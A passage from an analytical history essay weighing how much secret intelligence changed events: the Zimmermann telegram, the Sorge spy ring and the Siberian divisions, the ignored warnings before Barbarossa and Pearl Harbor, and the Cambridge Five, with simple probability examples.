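Congress would hardly have declared war without a request from Wilson, so the telegram's effect on him also matters. He had been letting Germany send messages over the American diplomatic cable in the hope of making peace, and learning that Zimmermann had used it to plot against the United States must have damaged his remaining trust in Germany. It may have made him readier to choose war after the sinkings of mid-March, but he would have faced those sinkings without the telegram, and more were certain to follow.

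The *Cryptologic Quarterly* article calls the decryption of the telegram the greatest codebreaking triumph of the war, but concludes that the United States would very probably have joined eventually and that the decrypt greatly hastened its entry. "Greatly" seems too strong. A delay of some weeks without the decrypt is easier to defend, and there might have been no delay at all.

A few weeks could have mattered more than usual that spring because, by April 1917, Britain had nearly run out of the gold and securities with which it paid for American supplies. American government loans began that month, and a delay in American entry until the summer might have forced Britain to cut its orders sharply. This is the best remaining argument for Tuchman's view, but it holds only if the telegram brought American entry forward by months. The telegram probably belongs at the lower end of the second grade,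 which covers secrets that changed when an event happened.

### Reading the Americans' own messages

Hall was hiding both the interception of the cable and the fact that British codebreakers were reading the American government's own messages. Larsen (2016), in *British Codebreaking and American Diplomatic Telegrams, 1914-1915*, shows that a War Office unit, MI1(b), read the American messages, although Ehrman's review attributes this to Hall's office, which was separate.

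The State Department's codes were weak because their code groups ran in alphabetical order. In an invented example, if codebreakers know that 4100 means "negotiate" and 4180 means "note", then 4140 must be a word between them, such as "neutral". Each solved word narrows the possibilities for its neighbours, so codebreakers can solve the last part of the codebook quickly. MI1(b), which had only eight people in January 1916, still needed most of 1915 to reconstruct the codebook. Its decrypt of a telegram from 25 September 1915 has many gaps, while those from late January 1916 are full and accurate. Larsen therefore concludes that the unit finished between those dates, and rejects earlier claims that Britain had read American codes from the start of the war.

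Wilson's adviser Edward House visited Europe twice to explore a peace settlement. The British apparently could not read the detailed reports he sent in the first half of 1915. They did read his telegrams in early 1916, but by then he was keeping them short and vague.

Larsen argues in *Plotting for peace* that these decrypts affected the much larger decision of whether to negotiate peace. In 1916 Britain was increasingly dependent on American money, and Prime Minister Herbert Asquith and his allies were secretly considering a settlement with Wilson's help. The intelligence services tried to undermine this effort, and the decrypts helped Asquith's rivals in the cabinet. Asquith lost office that December.

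If the decrypts prevented peace talks, they may have changed the course of the war far more than the Zimmermann telegram did. But Asquith had other troubles, including the enormous losses on the Somme, and winning the argument in London would not have ended the war unless Germany had also offered terms that Britain and France could accept. At the time, German naval leaders were promising that U-boats could defeat Britain within six months.

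## The Sorge spy ring and the Soviet divisions in the Far East

Germany invaded the Soviet Union on 22 June 1941, and Japan, which was neutral but had a large army on the Soviet border in Manchuria, was deciding whether to join in. Richard Sorge, a Soviet spy in Tokyo, reported that Japan would probably not attack that year. In the popular story, his report let Stalin bring his Siberian troops west in time to save Moscow. McTaggart writes in an article for the Warfare History Network that Stalin relied mainly on "the word of one man" and ordered "division after division" to the front.

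### The ring in Tokyo

Sorge had a German father and a Russian mother, fought for Germany in the First World War and then became a communist. He joined Soviet military intelligence, later called the GRU, in 1929 and moved to Tokyo in 1933 as a correspondent for German newspapers. Shimizu's *Undecided Decision*, a paper from Japan's defence research institute, says Sorge's most important source was Eugen Ott, the German military attaché who became ambassador in 1938. Oleson's *Richard Sorge* (2024) adds that Sorge, who had joined the Nazi Party, often worked inside the embassy and helped with its own intelligence.

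Hotsumi Ozaki gave the ring its access to the Japanese government. He was a journalist and China expert who had known Sorge in Shanghai, and by 1941 he was advising the prime minister, Fumimaro Konoe. Yotoku Miyagi, a painter, collected news about army units. Max Clausen radioed the reports in code to Moscow by way of the Soviet Far East. Saitō's *A Fresh Look at a Legendary Spy* (2023), a review of the published telegrams, mentions that Clausen lost interest in the work and began leaving out parts of the reports.

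### How reassurance frees divisions

Knowing that Japan would not attack could not add a single soldier to the Red Army, but it could free soldiers who were guarding against Japan. A simple rule for each division is to move it west if:

> benefit in the west > chance of an attack in the east × extra loss there without the division

Suppose the benefit is 1 and the extra loss is 4. The division should then go west if the chance of a Japanese attack is below 25%. A report that lowers the chance from 40% to 15% justifies moving the division, but one that lowers it from 20% to 5% changes nothing, because the division should have left already. If a German breakthrough raises the benefit to 3, the limit becomes 75%, so the division should go even without news from Tokyo.

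The chance of a Japanese attack depended on how many Soviet divisions stayed in the Far East. In *The Role of Intelligence in Thwarting the Japanese Attack on the USSR*, Zorikhin (2025) uses Japanese records to show that the army's General Staff had set conditions for an attack. It thought one would be possible in September if the Soviets cut their rifle divisions in the east from 30 to 15, and their tanks and aircraft by a third. If Stalin had relied too heavily on a report that Japan would not attack and emptied the region of troops, Japan might have attacked after all.

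### What Sorge reported

On 2 July Japan's leaders agreed to advance into southern French Indochina and also to prepare in secret for an attack on the Soviet Union. These are Sorge's main messages from then on:

| Date in 1941 | What he told Moscow |
| --- | --- |
| 3 July | The German attaché expected Japan to enter the war within five weeks, and Ozaki expected it in six. Ozaki also reported that the government would keep to its neutrality pact with the Soviet Union and send three divisions to Saigon |
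| 12 July | Japan would join in if the Red Army lost, but "if there is no defeat, then they will maintain neutrality" |
| 11 August | The General Staff might attack without the government's consent, so the Soviet army should stay on full alert |
| 23 August | Japan had 25 to 30 divisions in Manchuria and could still attack near Vladivostok, but many soldiers were getting "short trousers", which suggested the tropics |
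| 11 September | Ott had given up hope of a Japanese attack in 1941 |
| 14 September | Ozaki thought Japan had probably dropped the attack and the danger would pass after the 15th, though at least 700,000 troops would stay in Manchuria to prepare for the spring |
| 4 October | The army's rail traffic in Manchuria was shrinking, which meant no attack before the end of the winter |

After his arrest on 18 October, Sorge told his interrogators that he had been convinced in July that Japan would wait and see in the north, and that he had reported this immediately. His telegrams are much less clear, and anyone in Moscow who read them in order would have had good reason to stay worried until September. Shimizu defends the muddled reporting of 3 July as an accurate picture of a government that had not yet decided.

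Some of the best evidence came from the railways. In July the Japanese army in Manchuria asked the local railway company for 3,000 skilled engineers to convert any stretches of the Trans-Siberian line it captured to the narrower standard gauge. It soon reduced the request to 1,500, and by mid-September to 50. Because an invasion of Siberia would have required these engineers, the cuts suggested that the army no longer planned to invade that autumn.

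Japan had already decided not to attack the Soviet Union in 1941 when Sorge sent his clearest message. According to Zorikhin, army headquarters drafted that decision on 9 August, five weeks before the message, and in early September the government and the emperor approved a policy of avoiding war with the Soviet Union. The draft's two main reasons were that the Soviet Union was not going to collapse that year and that an American oil embargo had made another war very unattractive. Japanese intelligence also believed that the Soviets still had three times as many tanks in the region as Japan and at least four times as many aircraft. The forces that Stalin kept in the east were therefore part of the reason he could safely move others.

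### Which divisions went west

Nigel Askey's self-published study, *The Siberian Divisions and the Battle for Moscow in 1941-42*, traces all 28 divisions that existed on 22 June and moved west from the Urals, Siberia, Central Asia or the Far East before the end of the year. The June and July dates below show when a division was transferred, and the later dates show when it joined a new army.

| Period | Divisions | Origin and destination |
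| --- | --- | --- |
| June | 11 | Nine were rifle divisions from the Urals and Siberia, already moving or under orders when Germany invaded |
| July | 3 | One mountain rifle, one mechanised and one mountain cavalry division |
| September | 3 | All from the Far East and neighbouring Transbaikal, and all sent to the north-west, towards Leningrad and Finland |
| October and November | 11 | Eight from the Far East and Transbaikal and three from Central Asia. Eight of the 11 joined armies that could have defended Moscow |

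At least half of the 28 divisions had moved before Sorge's message of 14 September, and the three that joined their new armies in September had probably set off before anyone could act on it. Askey calls the story of the Siberian divisions a myth in every respect, including the timing.

On timing he goes too far. Most of the early divisions had not been guarding against Japan in the first place. Among the 11 that left the Far East and Transbaikal from August onwards, eight arrived in October or November, roughly when the popular story needs them. The story has more trouble with the numbers. Only five of those eight went to armies defending Moscow, since the others fought further north. (The three Central Asian divisions did go to the Moscow area, but a report about Japan's intentions would hardly have been needed to release them.)

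Askey's count also leaves out divisions that the Soviets raised after the invasion. Kornoukhova and Yakimets (2026), in *Transfer of Troops from the Far Eastern Military District*, mention two of these, the 413th, which fought at Tula, south of Moscow, and the 415th. Adding them brings the total to at least seven divisions. Zorikhin counts 16 rifle and seven tank divisions transferred from the whole region east of Lake Baikal between March and December, but these went to every part of the front, and some were transferred before the invasion. Shimizu's statement that there was no large relocation to Moscow before the winter is hard to reconcile with either source.

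Kornoukhova and Yakimets estimate that troops from the Far East and Siberia made up 9.6 to 16% of Moscow's defenders, but their figures of 120,000 to 200,000 men out of 1.25 to 1.5 million give a range of 8 to 16%. If the seven divisions from the Far East and Transbaikal had 10,000 to 12,000 men each, they supplied only about 5 to 7% of the defenders. Most of the reserves the Soviet Union used in the second half of 1941 were new units. Askey counts 182 new rifle divisions and 43 militia divisions across the whole front.

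A small share of the troops can still matter a great deal if they are good and arrive at the right moment. The 32nd Rifle Division held up the Germans near Borodino in October, when few other Soviet troops stood on the road to Moscow. The 78th travelled in 36 trains. The last left the Vladivostok area on 17 October, and by 28 October the division's units were unloading near Istra, west of the capital. It fought well enough to become a Guards division, the Soviet title for elite units. Kornoukhova and Yakimets think that losing the sectors these divisions held would probably have meant losing Moscow. That may be too strong, and even if it is right, it doesn't prove that Sorge's intelligence was decisive.

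### Why they left in October

On 12 October Soviet headquarters ordered the Far Eastern Front to send five divisions towards Moscow, at up to 12 trains a day. Sorge's message of 14 September was by then four weeks old, but the Germans had encircled four Soviet armies near Vyazma only five days before the order. General Zhukov, who had just taken over the defence of Moscow, was asking for reserves. The need for troops in the west was now so great that Stalin would probably have sent the divisions even if he had thought a Japanese attack quite likely.

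Stalin also had other reasons to think a Japanese attack unlikely. Japan had occupied southern Indochina in July, and everybody knew about the American sanctions that followed. The Japanese had planned to start on 29 August and finish by mid-October, before the Siberian winter, so even without a spy he could work out that every week without an attack made one less likely.

Soviet codebreakers were another source. In *The Sword and the Shield* (1999), Christopher Andrew and Vasili Mitrokhin report that a team under Sergei Tolstoy broke Japan's main diplomatic cipher in the autumn of 1941, and that its decrypts showed Japan would not attack. They credit Tolstoy and Sorge together with making the transfers possible. But it isn't clear that the decrypts came in time for the order of 12 October. One of the best known, an instruction to tell Hitler that Japan would concentrate on the south, dates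 from late November.

Troops had already been moving for months. *Troop Movements* (1941), published in New Zealand's Ashburton Guardian on 2 August, carried a Japanese agency report that travellers from Moscow had seen heavy military traffic going both west and east on the Trans-Siberian railway.

### Did Stalin believe him?

Moscow had long distrusted Sorge. Jan Berzin, the intelligence chief who recruited him, had died in Stalin's purges. Kulanov and Sharova (2023), in *New Aspects of "The Case of Richard Sorge"*, draw on newly published Russian documents to explain how the suspicion spread. Intelligence officers whom Stalin's police had arrested named nearly all their colleagues under torture, including Sorge, who then officially became a suspected German agent. When headquarters doubted him, it also cut his money. (They reject one popular sign of distrust, his change of codename from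 Ramsay to Inson in 1941, because nearly every Soviet military intelligence officer abroad got a new codename that spring.)

Sorge's standing should have improved by July, since he had been right about the German invasion. Stalin and three other leaders initialled the telegram of 12 July, which shows only that they saw it, though Oleson takes it as a sign that they had begun to trust him. When the message of 14 September arrived, Konstantin Kolganov, a senior GRU officer, wrote on it that it needed careful checking against other sources.

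Soviet actions are better evidence than the comments written on telegrams. Zorikhin reports that while divisions were leaving, Japanese intelligence identified eight new rifle divisions forming in the east to replace them. At the start of 1942 it still counted 23 divisions there. Stalin acted as if he thought an attack unlikely but did not want to risk the Far East on that judgment. He would have done much the same without Sorge's reports.

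### Crediting one source when several agree

Suppose Moscow thought at the start of September that there was a 40% chance of a Japanese attack that autumn, and then got three independent pieces of evidence: the lateness of the season, the decrypts and Sorge's message. Suppose also that each was three times as likely to appear if Japan was not going to attack as if it was.

| Evidence received | Chance of an attack |
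| --- | --- |
| None | 40% |
| Any one of the three | 18% |
| Any two | 7% |
| All three | 2% |

If a division can leave the Far East once the chance of a Japanese attack falls below 25%, any one of the three pieces of evidence is enough. Sorge's message would have been decisive if it had arrived alone, but it changes no decision when the other two are already available. Removing each source in turn therefore gives none of them credit, which seems unfair. Splitting the credit equally might be a reasonable way to recognize each source, but it doesn't show whether history would have gone differently without Sorge. To answer that, the other evidence has to stay in place. In this example, removing the decrypts as well as Sorge's message still leaves the chance at 18%, because anybody could see that winter was coming.

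The sources also have to be independent. Moscow received information from Ott, Ozaki and Miyagi through Sorge, so an officer who suspected Sorge had to doubt all three. A decrypt containing the same information was more valuable to Moscow than a fourth agent in the ring would have been.

Shimizu finds no proof that Sorge's intelligence affected Soviet strategy. The intelligence may well have made the order of 12 October easier to give, or let a few trains leave some days earlier, but there is no good reason to think that the divisions would have stayed in the east without it. Sorge's ring was probably most valuable for its ability to warn of an imminent Japanese attack. Such a warning was the report most likely to change where the divisions went, but Sorge never had cause to send one that autumn.

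## Why the warnings before Barbarossa and Pearl Harbor failed

Earlier in 1941 Sorge had warned that Germany was about to attack the Soviet Union, but Stalin had dismissed the warning. On 22 June about three million German soldiers and half a million troops from Germany's allies invaded in Operation Barbarossa, and German aircraft destroyed much of the Soviet air force on the ground. On 7 December Japanese carrier aircraft surprised the American Pacific Fleet at Pearl Harbor in Hawaii and killed 2,403 people, although American codebreakers had been reading Japan's diplomatic messages for more than a year. Stalin had nearly all the information he needed, while the Americans had much less than people often suppose.

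### The warnings to Stalin

Barton Whaley's 1973 book *Codeword Barbarossa* lists 84 warnings that probably reached Soviet intelligence, according to a review by Stine (1974). *What Stalin Knew* (Steury, 2006) mentions another count of 87.

Some of the warnings before Barbarossa came from foreign governments. On 20 March 1941 Sumner Welles, the acting US secretary of state, confirmed to the Soviet ambassador that Germany was planning to attack the Soviet Union. He recorded the conversation the same day in *Memorandum by the Acting Secretary of State (Welles) Regarding A Conversation* (Welles, 1941). On 3 April Winston Churchill wrote to Stalin that Germany had begun moving tank divisions from Romania to southern Poland and had stopped only because of a revolt in Serbia. Churchill knew this from Enigma decrypts (Churchill Archives Centre, 1941), but he could not reveal the source to Stalin,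 who had to take his word for it.

Soviet agents supplied many more. These examples come from Gateway to Russia's *Did Stalin know Germany was going to attack the USSR?*, Military Review's *1941. Intelligence about the headquarters of the German armies and tank groups*, Film Inspector (2020) and the military history site Weapons and Warfare:

| Date | Source | Warning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 29 December 1940 | Soviet intelligence | Attack in March 1941 |
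| 17 April 1941 | Prague | Attack in the second half of June |
| 19 May | An agent called "Costa" | 120 German divisions in Poland, 200 on the border by the end of June, and an offensive against Ukraine in early July |
| 21 May | Sorge | War might begin at the end of May |
| 1 June | Sorge | Attack around 15 June |
| 20 June | Sorge | The German ambassador thought war inevitable (no date) |
| 21 June, 7 p.m. | Gerhard Kegel, a spy in the German embassy in Moscow | Embassy staff expected war that night |

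The closest Sorge came to the date of the invasion was 15 June, though popular accounts often credit him with the exact day. ibiblio's *Analytical List of Documents* includes a German naval attaché's report of 24 April that the British ambassador in Moscow was predicting war on 22 June, the correct date. Hitler did not settle on that date until 30 April, so the ambassador must have been guessing. With so many predictions circulating, one was likely to be right by chance, and nobody in Moscow could have known in April which one it would be.

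The best report came from Berlin on 16 June. Pavel Fitin, who ran the foreign intelligence branch of the Soviet security service, had a source in the German Air Ministry. In *Soviet Intelligence in World War II*, a memoir he wrote in 1970, Fitin (2015) recalls that this source gave the invasion date as 22 June. (Weapons and Warfare lists a report from 16 June as giving 22 to 25 June, so Fitin may have remembered the date as more precise than it was.) Stalin summoned Fitin the next day and asked who the source was. Fitin vouched for the man, but Stalin said, "Disinformation! You are free to go." Fitin and his superior immediately telegraphed Berlin to check the report, but the invasion began before they got an answer.

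### Why he did not believe them

By 21 June at least fourteen of the dates predicted in these reports had passed without an attack. Some of the early reports were probably accurate when the agents sent them, since Hitler had originally wanted his forces ready by mid-May and then postponed. Stalin could not easily tell a good source with outdated information from a bad source. In March his head of military intelligence, Filipp Golikov, had passed on reports of an attack between mid-May and mid-June but commented that they were probably disinformation.

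The Germans could not hide the troops on the border, so they gave false reasons for them. At first they leaked that the troops were training for an invasion of Britain. Later they spread rumours that Hitler would issue an ultimatum, perhaps demanding a long lease on Ukraine, and that the troops were there to add pressure. This was a good lie because each new German division was as consistent with an ultimatum as with an invasion. It also implied that Stalin would get notice, so he could wait for the demands and then negotiate until autumn, when it would be too late in the year to attack.

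Stalin had reasons to find this plausible. Germany was getting badly needed supplies from the Soviet Union, and it had lost the First World War fighting on two fronts. Golikov's estimates also made the build-up look less alarming than it was. He put 120 to 122 German divisions opposite the Soviet Union, when there were really 154, and 122 to 126 against Britain.

Stalin rightly suspected the British of trying to drag him into their war. In May Hitler's deputy, Rudolf Hess, flew to Britain on a peace mission of his own. *Stalin, Trump, and the Politics of Narcissism* (Roberts, 2018) describes how the British kept Hess isolated and spread rumours that he was offering an alliance against the Soviet Union. Hess's isolation and the rumours made Britain's genuine warnings harder for Stalin to believe.

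Officials were also afraid to contradict Stalin. General Georgy Zhukov, the chief of the General Staff, later said that anyone who told Stalin plainly that he was wrong might be taken off "to have coffee with Beria", the head of the secret police. Ivan Proskurov, Golikov's predecessor, insisted on telling Stalin the truth and was shot in October 1941, while Golikov prospered despite suppressing or altering unwelcome reports.

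Roberts objects that plenty of unwelcome intelligence still reached Stalin, who sometimes lost his temper over it but did not stop it coming. On one report from a source in the German air force, he wrote that the source should be told to do something obscene with his mother. So fear probably discouraged people from telling Stalin what the intelligence meant more than it discouraged them from passing it on.

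### Whaley, Gorodetsky and Murphy

Historians disagree about which of these causes mattered most. Whaley emphasises deception, arguing that Soviet intelligence collected good information but the Germans achieved surprise by feeding the Soviets a false explanation.

Gabriel Gorodetsky traces the failure of the warnings before Barbarossa to Stalin's foreign policy. In *Roundtable XX-30* (Pons, Gorodetsky and colleagues, 2019), a discussion of a Stalin biography, he says Stalin expected a peace conference by 1942 and hoped to gain secure borders from it. In his view, Stalin was therefore appeasing Hitler, and Stalin's analysts fitted their conclusions to that policy.

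In his 2005 book *What Stalin Knew*, the retired CIA officer David Murphy draws on newly published Soviet documents and blames Stalin for the failure of the warnings before Barbarossa. He also reprints two letters, of uncertain authenticity, in which Hitler assures Stalin, on his honour as a head of state, that he will not attack. Steury, reviewing the book, agrees that Stalin's intelligence services served him well but thinks Murphy counts too many things as warnings, such as Hitler's visit to the port of Gotenhafen in May 1941, which was to see two battleships.

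British analysts had nothing to fear from Stalin, yet Gorodetsky points out that until the end of May British intelligence also took the German build-up for pressure before negotiations. That supports him and Whaley, since a competent service with access to Enigma believed much the same story. But in June the British, unlike Stalin, increasingly accepted that an attack was coming, though some officials still expected an ultimatum. Deception is a good explanation for Stalin's mistake in April, but Murphy's explanation is better by the third week of June.

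Stalin took some precautions against a German attack. He had moved about 2.7 million men to the west, and late on 21 June he approved an order warning that the Germans might attack on the 22nd or 23rd, but it reached many units too late. He had refused to let the troops take up firing positions earlier because he thought this might give Hitler an excuse to attack, or let German generals start a war on their own.

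### What the Americans could read

In *Pearl Harbor*, the classic study of the attack, Wohlstetter (1962) begins by asking why the United States was unprepared even though it could read top-secret Japanese codes. These codes were mainly diplomatic, and Japan's diplomats did not know about the plan to attack Pearl Harbor. The fleet received its orders by other means or in naval codes such as JN-25, which were still mostly unreadable.

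One decrypt did point to Hawaii. In September 1941 Tokyo asked its consulate in Honolulu to divide Pearl Harbor into areas and report which ships were in each. Americans later called this the "bomb plot" message. In Pritzker Military Museum and Library's *Codebreaking and Espionage*, the historian John Prados says the head of naval communications decided not to send it to Hawaii because he thought it was routine. He had some reason to think so, because Tokyo was also asking about ships in Manila, Panama and American west coast ports, but Pearl Harbor was the only harbour for which it had asked for a grid.

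The last two weeks went like this:

| Date in 1941 | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 24 November | The Navy Department warns its Pacific commanders of a possible surprise move "in any direction", and mentions the Philippines and Guam |
| 26 November | Six Japanese carriers leave the Kuril Islands under radio silence |
| 27 November | Washington sends Hawaii a "war warning" that lists the Philippines, Thailand, Malaya and Borneo as likely targets. The army in Hawaii prepares for sabotage and parks its aircraft close together so that it can guard them |
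| 1–2 December | Japan changes its ships' radio call signs for the second time in a month. Edwin Layton, the Pacific Fleet's intelligence officer, cannot say where the main carriers are |
| 3 December | Hawaii learns that Japanese diplomats have orders to destroy their codes |
| 6 December | Codebreakers read the first 13 parts of a 14-part message to the Japanese embassy, and President Roosevelt takes it to mean war |
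| 7 December | They read the last part, and an instruction to deliver the message at 1 p.m. in Washington, which was 7:30 a.m. in Hawaii |

General Marshall sent a final warning about an hour before that deadline. The army's radio link to Hawaii was not working, so the warning went by commercial telegraph and reached the commanders after the attack.

American forces had two more chances to raise the alarm that morning. At about 6:45 an American destroyer sank a small submarine outside the harbour, and shortly after 7:00 a radar station picked up a large group of aircraft. The officer on duty at the command centre assumed they were American bombers arriving from California. The first bombs fell less than an hour later.

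### Signals and noise

Roberta Wohlstetter called the clues that pointed to the real attack "signals" and everything that pointed elsewhere "noise". Signals are easy to pick out after an attack, when analysts know what they pointed to. Before Pearl Harbor there was a lot of noise. History News Network's *Roberta Wohlstetter* lists Siberia, the Panama Canal and the Philippines among the other targets that intelligence suggested, and adds that earlier false alarms had made America less alert. Wohlstetter also found that the useful pieces of intelligence were scattered among several agencies. Bureaucracy slowed some of them, and officials withheld others to protect the source.

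Much of this noise was accurate. Japan did invade Malaya and the Philippines within hours of bombing Pearl Harbor. The mistake was to treat evidence of an attack in the south as evidence against one on Hawaii, when Japan could attack both.

The main objection to Wohlstetter is that there was hardly any signal to find. The historian David Kahn argued in the early 1990s that none of the intelligence the Americans had read mentioned an attack on Pearl Harbor. Dahl (2013) examines a wider set of cases in *Intelligence and Surprise Attack* and similarly concludes that preventing surprise depends more on acquiring precise tactical intelligence than on imagination or better analysis.

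There had been general warnings. E-International Relations quotes a letter that Richmond Turner, the navy's war plans chief, drafted in January 1941, calling a surprise attack on the fleet or base at Pearl Harbor "easily possible". Around the same time, the Peruvian envoy in Tokyo passed on a third-hand rumour that Japan was planning one. But Japan's naval headquarters did not agree to the plan until mid-October, so no spy could have reported a firm decision before then. Commanders could not keep crews at their guns from January to December on a warning that an attack was possible.

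The objection seems mostly right. Someone who put together all the decrypts available on 6 December could have predicted war that weekend and should have thought about Hawaii. To be confident of an attack there, they would have needed to know where the Japanese carriers were or to read the Japanese naval messages. American codebreakers had intercepted such messages that autumn but could not read them until after the war, when they found references to refuelling at sea and to torpedoes for shallow water that would have stood out at the time.

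### How much an alarm should change one's mind

Bayes' rule shows how far a warning should raise the estimated chance of an attack. Suppose the chance before any warning is 1%, and that alarms sound in 80% of cases where an attack is coming and 10% of cases where none is. After an alarm:

> chance of attack = (0.01 × 0.8) ÷ (0.01 × 0.8 + 0.99 × 0.1) = 0.008 ÷ 0.107 ≈ 7.5%

This surprises most people, who expect something close to 80%. The reason is that attacks are rare, so even a fairly low rate of false alarms produces far more false alarms than real ones. It is easier to see with 10,000 imaginary crises:

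| | Attack coming | No attack coming | Chance of attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before any alarm | 100 | 9,900 | 1% |
| One alarm | 80 | 990 | 7.5% |
| A second, independent alarm | 64 | 99 | 39% |
| A third | 51 | 10 | 84% |

The second alarm adds more than the first, but only if it is independent. The same condition applies to Sorge's sources. *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* applies this kind of updating to Pearl Harbor and also distinguishes independent alarms from dependent ones.

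This helps to explain how Stalin could receive more than eighty warnings and stay unconvinced. If he thought a single British plot lay behind them all, the eightieth told him little more than the first. The troop movements should still have worried him, except that the ultimatum story made them just as likely without an invasion, and evidence that is equally likely either way changes nothing. All those missed dates hurt too. If false alarms sound in 50% of quiet cases instead of 10%, one alarm raises the chance of attack from 1% to only 1.6%. (His real mistake was in the inputs. By June 1941 a 1% prior would have been ridiculous.)

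By the rule used for the Far Eastern divisions, a precaution that would prevent losses 20 times as great as the burden of taking it is worth taking whenever the chance of attack is above 5%, so a 7.5% chance is enough. Spreading out parked aircraft and keeping ammunition next to the guns are precautions of this kind, and the failure to take them in Hawaii is harder to excuse than the failure to predict the attack. Stalin thought full mobilisation might itself start the war, so he would have needed a much higher probability of attack to order it, but dispersing his aircraft would have been much less provocative.

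### Are such failures inevitable?

The political scientist Richard Betts argued in a 1978 article that intelligence failures are inevitable. He attributed major failures mainly to the psychology of leaders, who often dismiss correct estimates, and only secondarily to analysts who miss relevant data. Wirtz (2024), in *Are Intelligence Failures Still Inevitable?*, describes the paradox that major failures happen even though accurate signals are always in the system beforehand.

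Betts thinks the usual remedies either don't work or create new problems. Worst-case analysis, for example, makes analysts quicker to sound the alarm. Suppose the analysts in the example above now catch 95% of attacks instead of 80%, but also sound the alarm 40% of the time when no attack is coming. An alarm then means only a 2.3% chance of attack, and leaders will learn to ignore it. They can also learn to ignore a devil's advocate once everybody knows that objecting is that person's job.

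Success is also hard to recognise. If analysts predict an attack and the enemy calls it off because the target is ready, the analysts appear to have been wrong. In an interview with War Room, an Army War College publication, Betts says that successes are far more numerous than failures but draw less attention. His claim that some failures will always occur doesn't imply that any particular one was unavoidable.

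Dahl compares failures with successes, including Pearl Harbor with Midway, and finds that warnings work when they are precise and go to leaders willing to act on them. Station HYPO's *The Battle of Midway Five Intelligence Takeaways for Today* (2025) argues that the intelligence officers before Midway knew exactly who needed their warning, and that person knew it was his job to respond. Before Pearl Harbor, it adds, everyone seemed to think somebody else had the whole picture.

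The two surprises of 1941 fit Dahl's conditions fairly well. Stalin rejected precise warnings, and the American commanders, who might well have listened, received none. Dahl doesn't solve the problem of how to get a receptive leader. Stalin would have mobilised for a dozen false dates if he had believed every warning, so a leader shouldn't be judged receptive just because he acted on one that turned out to be true. Nimitz was ready to believe his codebreakers in May 1942 partly because of the attack on Pearl Harbor six months before. Betts still seems to be right on this point. Governments can improve their collection and make it clear who has to respond, but they usually can't replace the leader, least of all in a dictatorship.

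### What the warnings could have changed

The warnings before Barbarossa are about as clear a case as there is of a state having secret information and not using it. By the value-of-information formula, they were worth almost nothing, because Stalin did nearly the same as he would have done without them. They could have been worth a great deal, because with even three or four days' notice the Soviet air force could have dispersed its aircraft and the troops could have been in position.

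It is less clear how much difference this would have made. Roberts thinks complacency was a greater failure than disbelief. Stalin and his generals expected to hold the Germans at the frontier and then counter-attack, so they thought misjudging the date would do little harm. A fully alert army following this plan would still have kept its best forces close to the border, where the Germans could encircle them. Since the Soviet Union eventually won anyway, the warnings belong in the third grade, an advantage that nobody used.

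Pearl Harbor is only partly a case of failed warning, because the United States never learned of Japan's plan to attack it. An hour's notice would have put fighters in the air and crews at their guns, and would surely have saved lives. A longer warning might not have helped the fleet. Nimitz later argued that it would have put to sea to meet six Japanese carriers and lost its ships in deep water, along with thousands more men. The ships instead sank in a shallow harbour, and six of the eight battleships there eventually returned to service.

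## Moles inside intelligence services: the Cambridge Five, Ames and Hanssen

In 1941 Stalin could not tell an honest agent from one repeating a British lie. A mole, an agent working inside a rival's government or intelligence service, can sometimes settle such questions by checking the rival's own files. Moscow had some of the best moles on record. Five Cambridge graduates spied for it inside the British state, mostly between the mid-1930s and 1951. Aldrich Ames of the CIA and Robert Hanssen of the FBI came later, and both were still spying in 1991, the year the Soviet Union collapsed.

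### What a mole can do that other spies cannot

Most spies steal secrets about weapons or policy. A mole in an intelligence service can also betray that service's agents and anyone hoping to join them. In 1945 Konstantin Volkov, a Soviet intelligence officer in Turkey, offered to defect to Britain and expose Soviet agents in London. The case went to Kim Philby, an officer in MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service. Philby was very probably one of the agents Volkov meant to expose. He told Moscow, and Soviet officers seized Volkov and executed him. According to The National Archives' *Confessions from the Cambridge Five*, Philby briefly admitted in 1963 that he had passed on the information.

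A mole can also tell his handlers which of their secrets the rival has discovered. While posted to Washington, Philby learned that codebreakers working on old Soviet telegrams were close to identifying Donald Maclean, another of the Five. Maclean fled to Moscow in May 1951, just before MI5, the British security service, was due to question him.

The third advantage of a mole is that he can help his service deceive its rival. During the Second World War, MI5 controlled nearly all of Germany's agents in Britain and used them to suggest that the main Allied landing would come near Calais. It could check whether the Germans believed this by reading their decrypted intelligence messages. A mole can also show whether a deception is working, by reporting which agents the rival trusts and how it tests them.

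A government can't always have all these benefits at once. If it arrests the agents a mole has named, it stops the leaks but warns the rival that something is wrong, and it can no longer use those agents to pass on lies.

### The Cambridge Five

Soviet intelligence recruited the Five in the 1930s. The document counts below come from KGB files and cover only 1941 to 1945.

| Spy | Most useful posts | Documents passed |
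| --- | --- | --- |
| Kim Philby | MI6 from 1941, including its anti-Soviet section from 1944 and liaison with the CIA in Washington, 1949–51 | 914 |
| Donald Maclean | Foreign Office from 1935, including the Washington embassy, 1944–48 | 4,593 |
| Guy Burgess | Foreign Office from 1944, including a minister's private office | 4,605 |
| Anthony Blunt | MI5, 1940–45 | 1,771 |
| John Cairncross | A minister's private office, then Bletchley Park and MI6 | 5,832 |

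Philby passed the fewest documents but probably did the most harm, so document counts are a poor guide to value. One page about Volkov mattered more to Moscow than hundreds of routine Foreign Office telegrams.

The Foreign Office papers must have helped Stalin at conferences. He went to Yalta in February 1945 knowing a good deal about what the British and Americans wanted. But the Red Army already occupied Poland, the main subject of dispute, and his allies could hardly have got much more on Poland even if he had known nothing.

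The National Archives calls "spy ring" a misnomer for the Cambridge Five because they operated independently to a significant degree. CBS News reports that, according to files released in 2014, their Soviet handlers saw them as hopeless drunks.

### When Moscow thought they were British plants

Christopher Andrew and Vasili Mitrokhin's *The Sword and the Shield* describes how Moscow suspected for much of the war that the Five were working for Britain. Elena Modrzhinskaya, an analyst at headquarters, could not believe that British intelligence would employ men with known communist pasts. Philby also kept reporting that MI6 had no important agents in the Soviet Union. Modrzhinskaya was sure that it had some, so she concluded that Philby was hiding them.

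He was telling the truth, but in October 1943 headquarters told its London officers that the Five were double agents. It sent an eight-man team, none of whom spoke English, to follow them and catch them meeting their British controllers. The suspicion faded in the summer of 1944, after other sources confirmed some of Philby's documents.

Modrzhinskaya's argument was wrong but plausible. A service that wants to plant a false agent has to let him hand over real secrets first, so good documents alone can't prove an agent is honest. Moscow kept accepting the material anyway, which probably limited the harm from the mistake. It could check reports about the German army against what happened at the front, but it couldn't check reports about British intentions that way.

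### Cairncross and the Battle of Kursk

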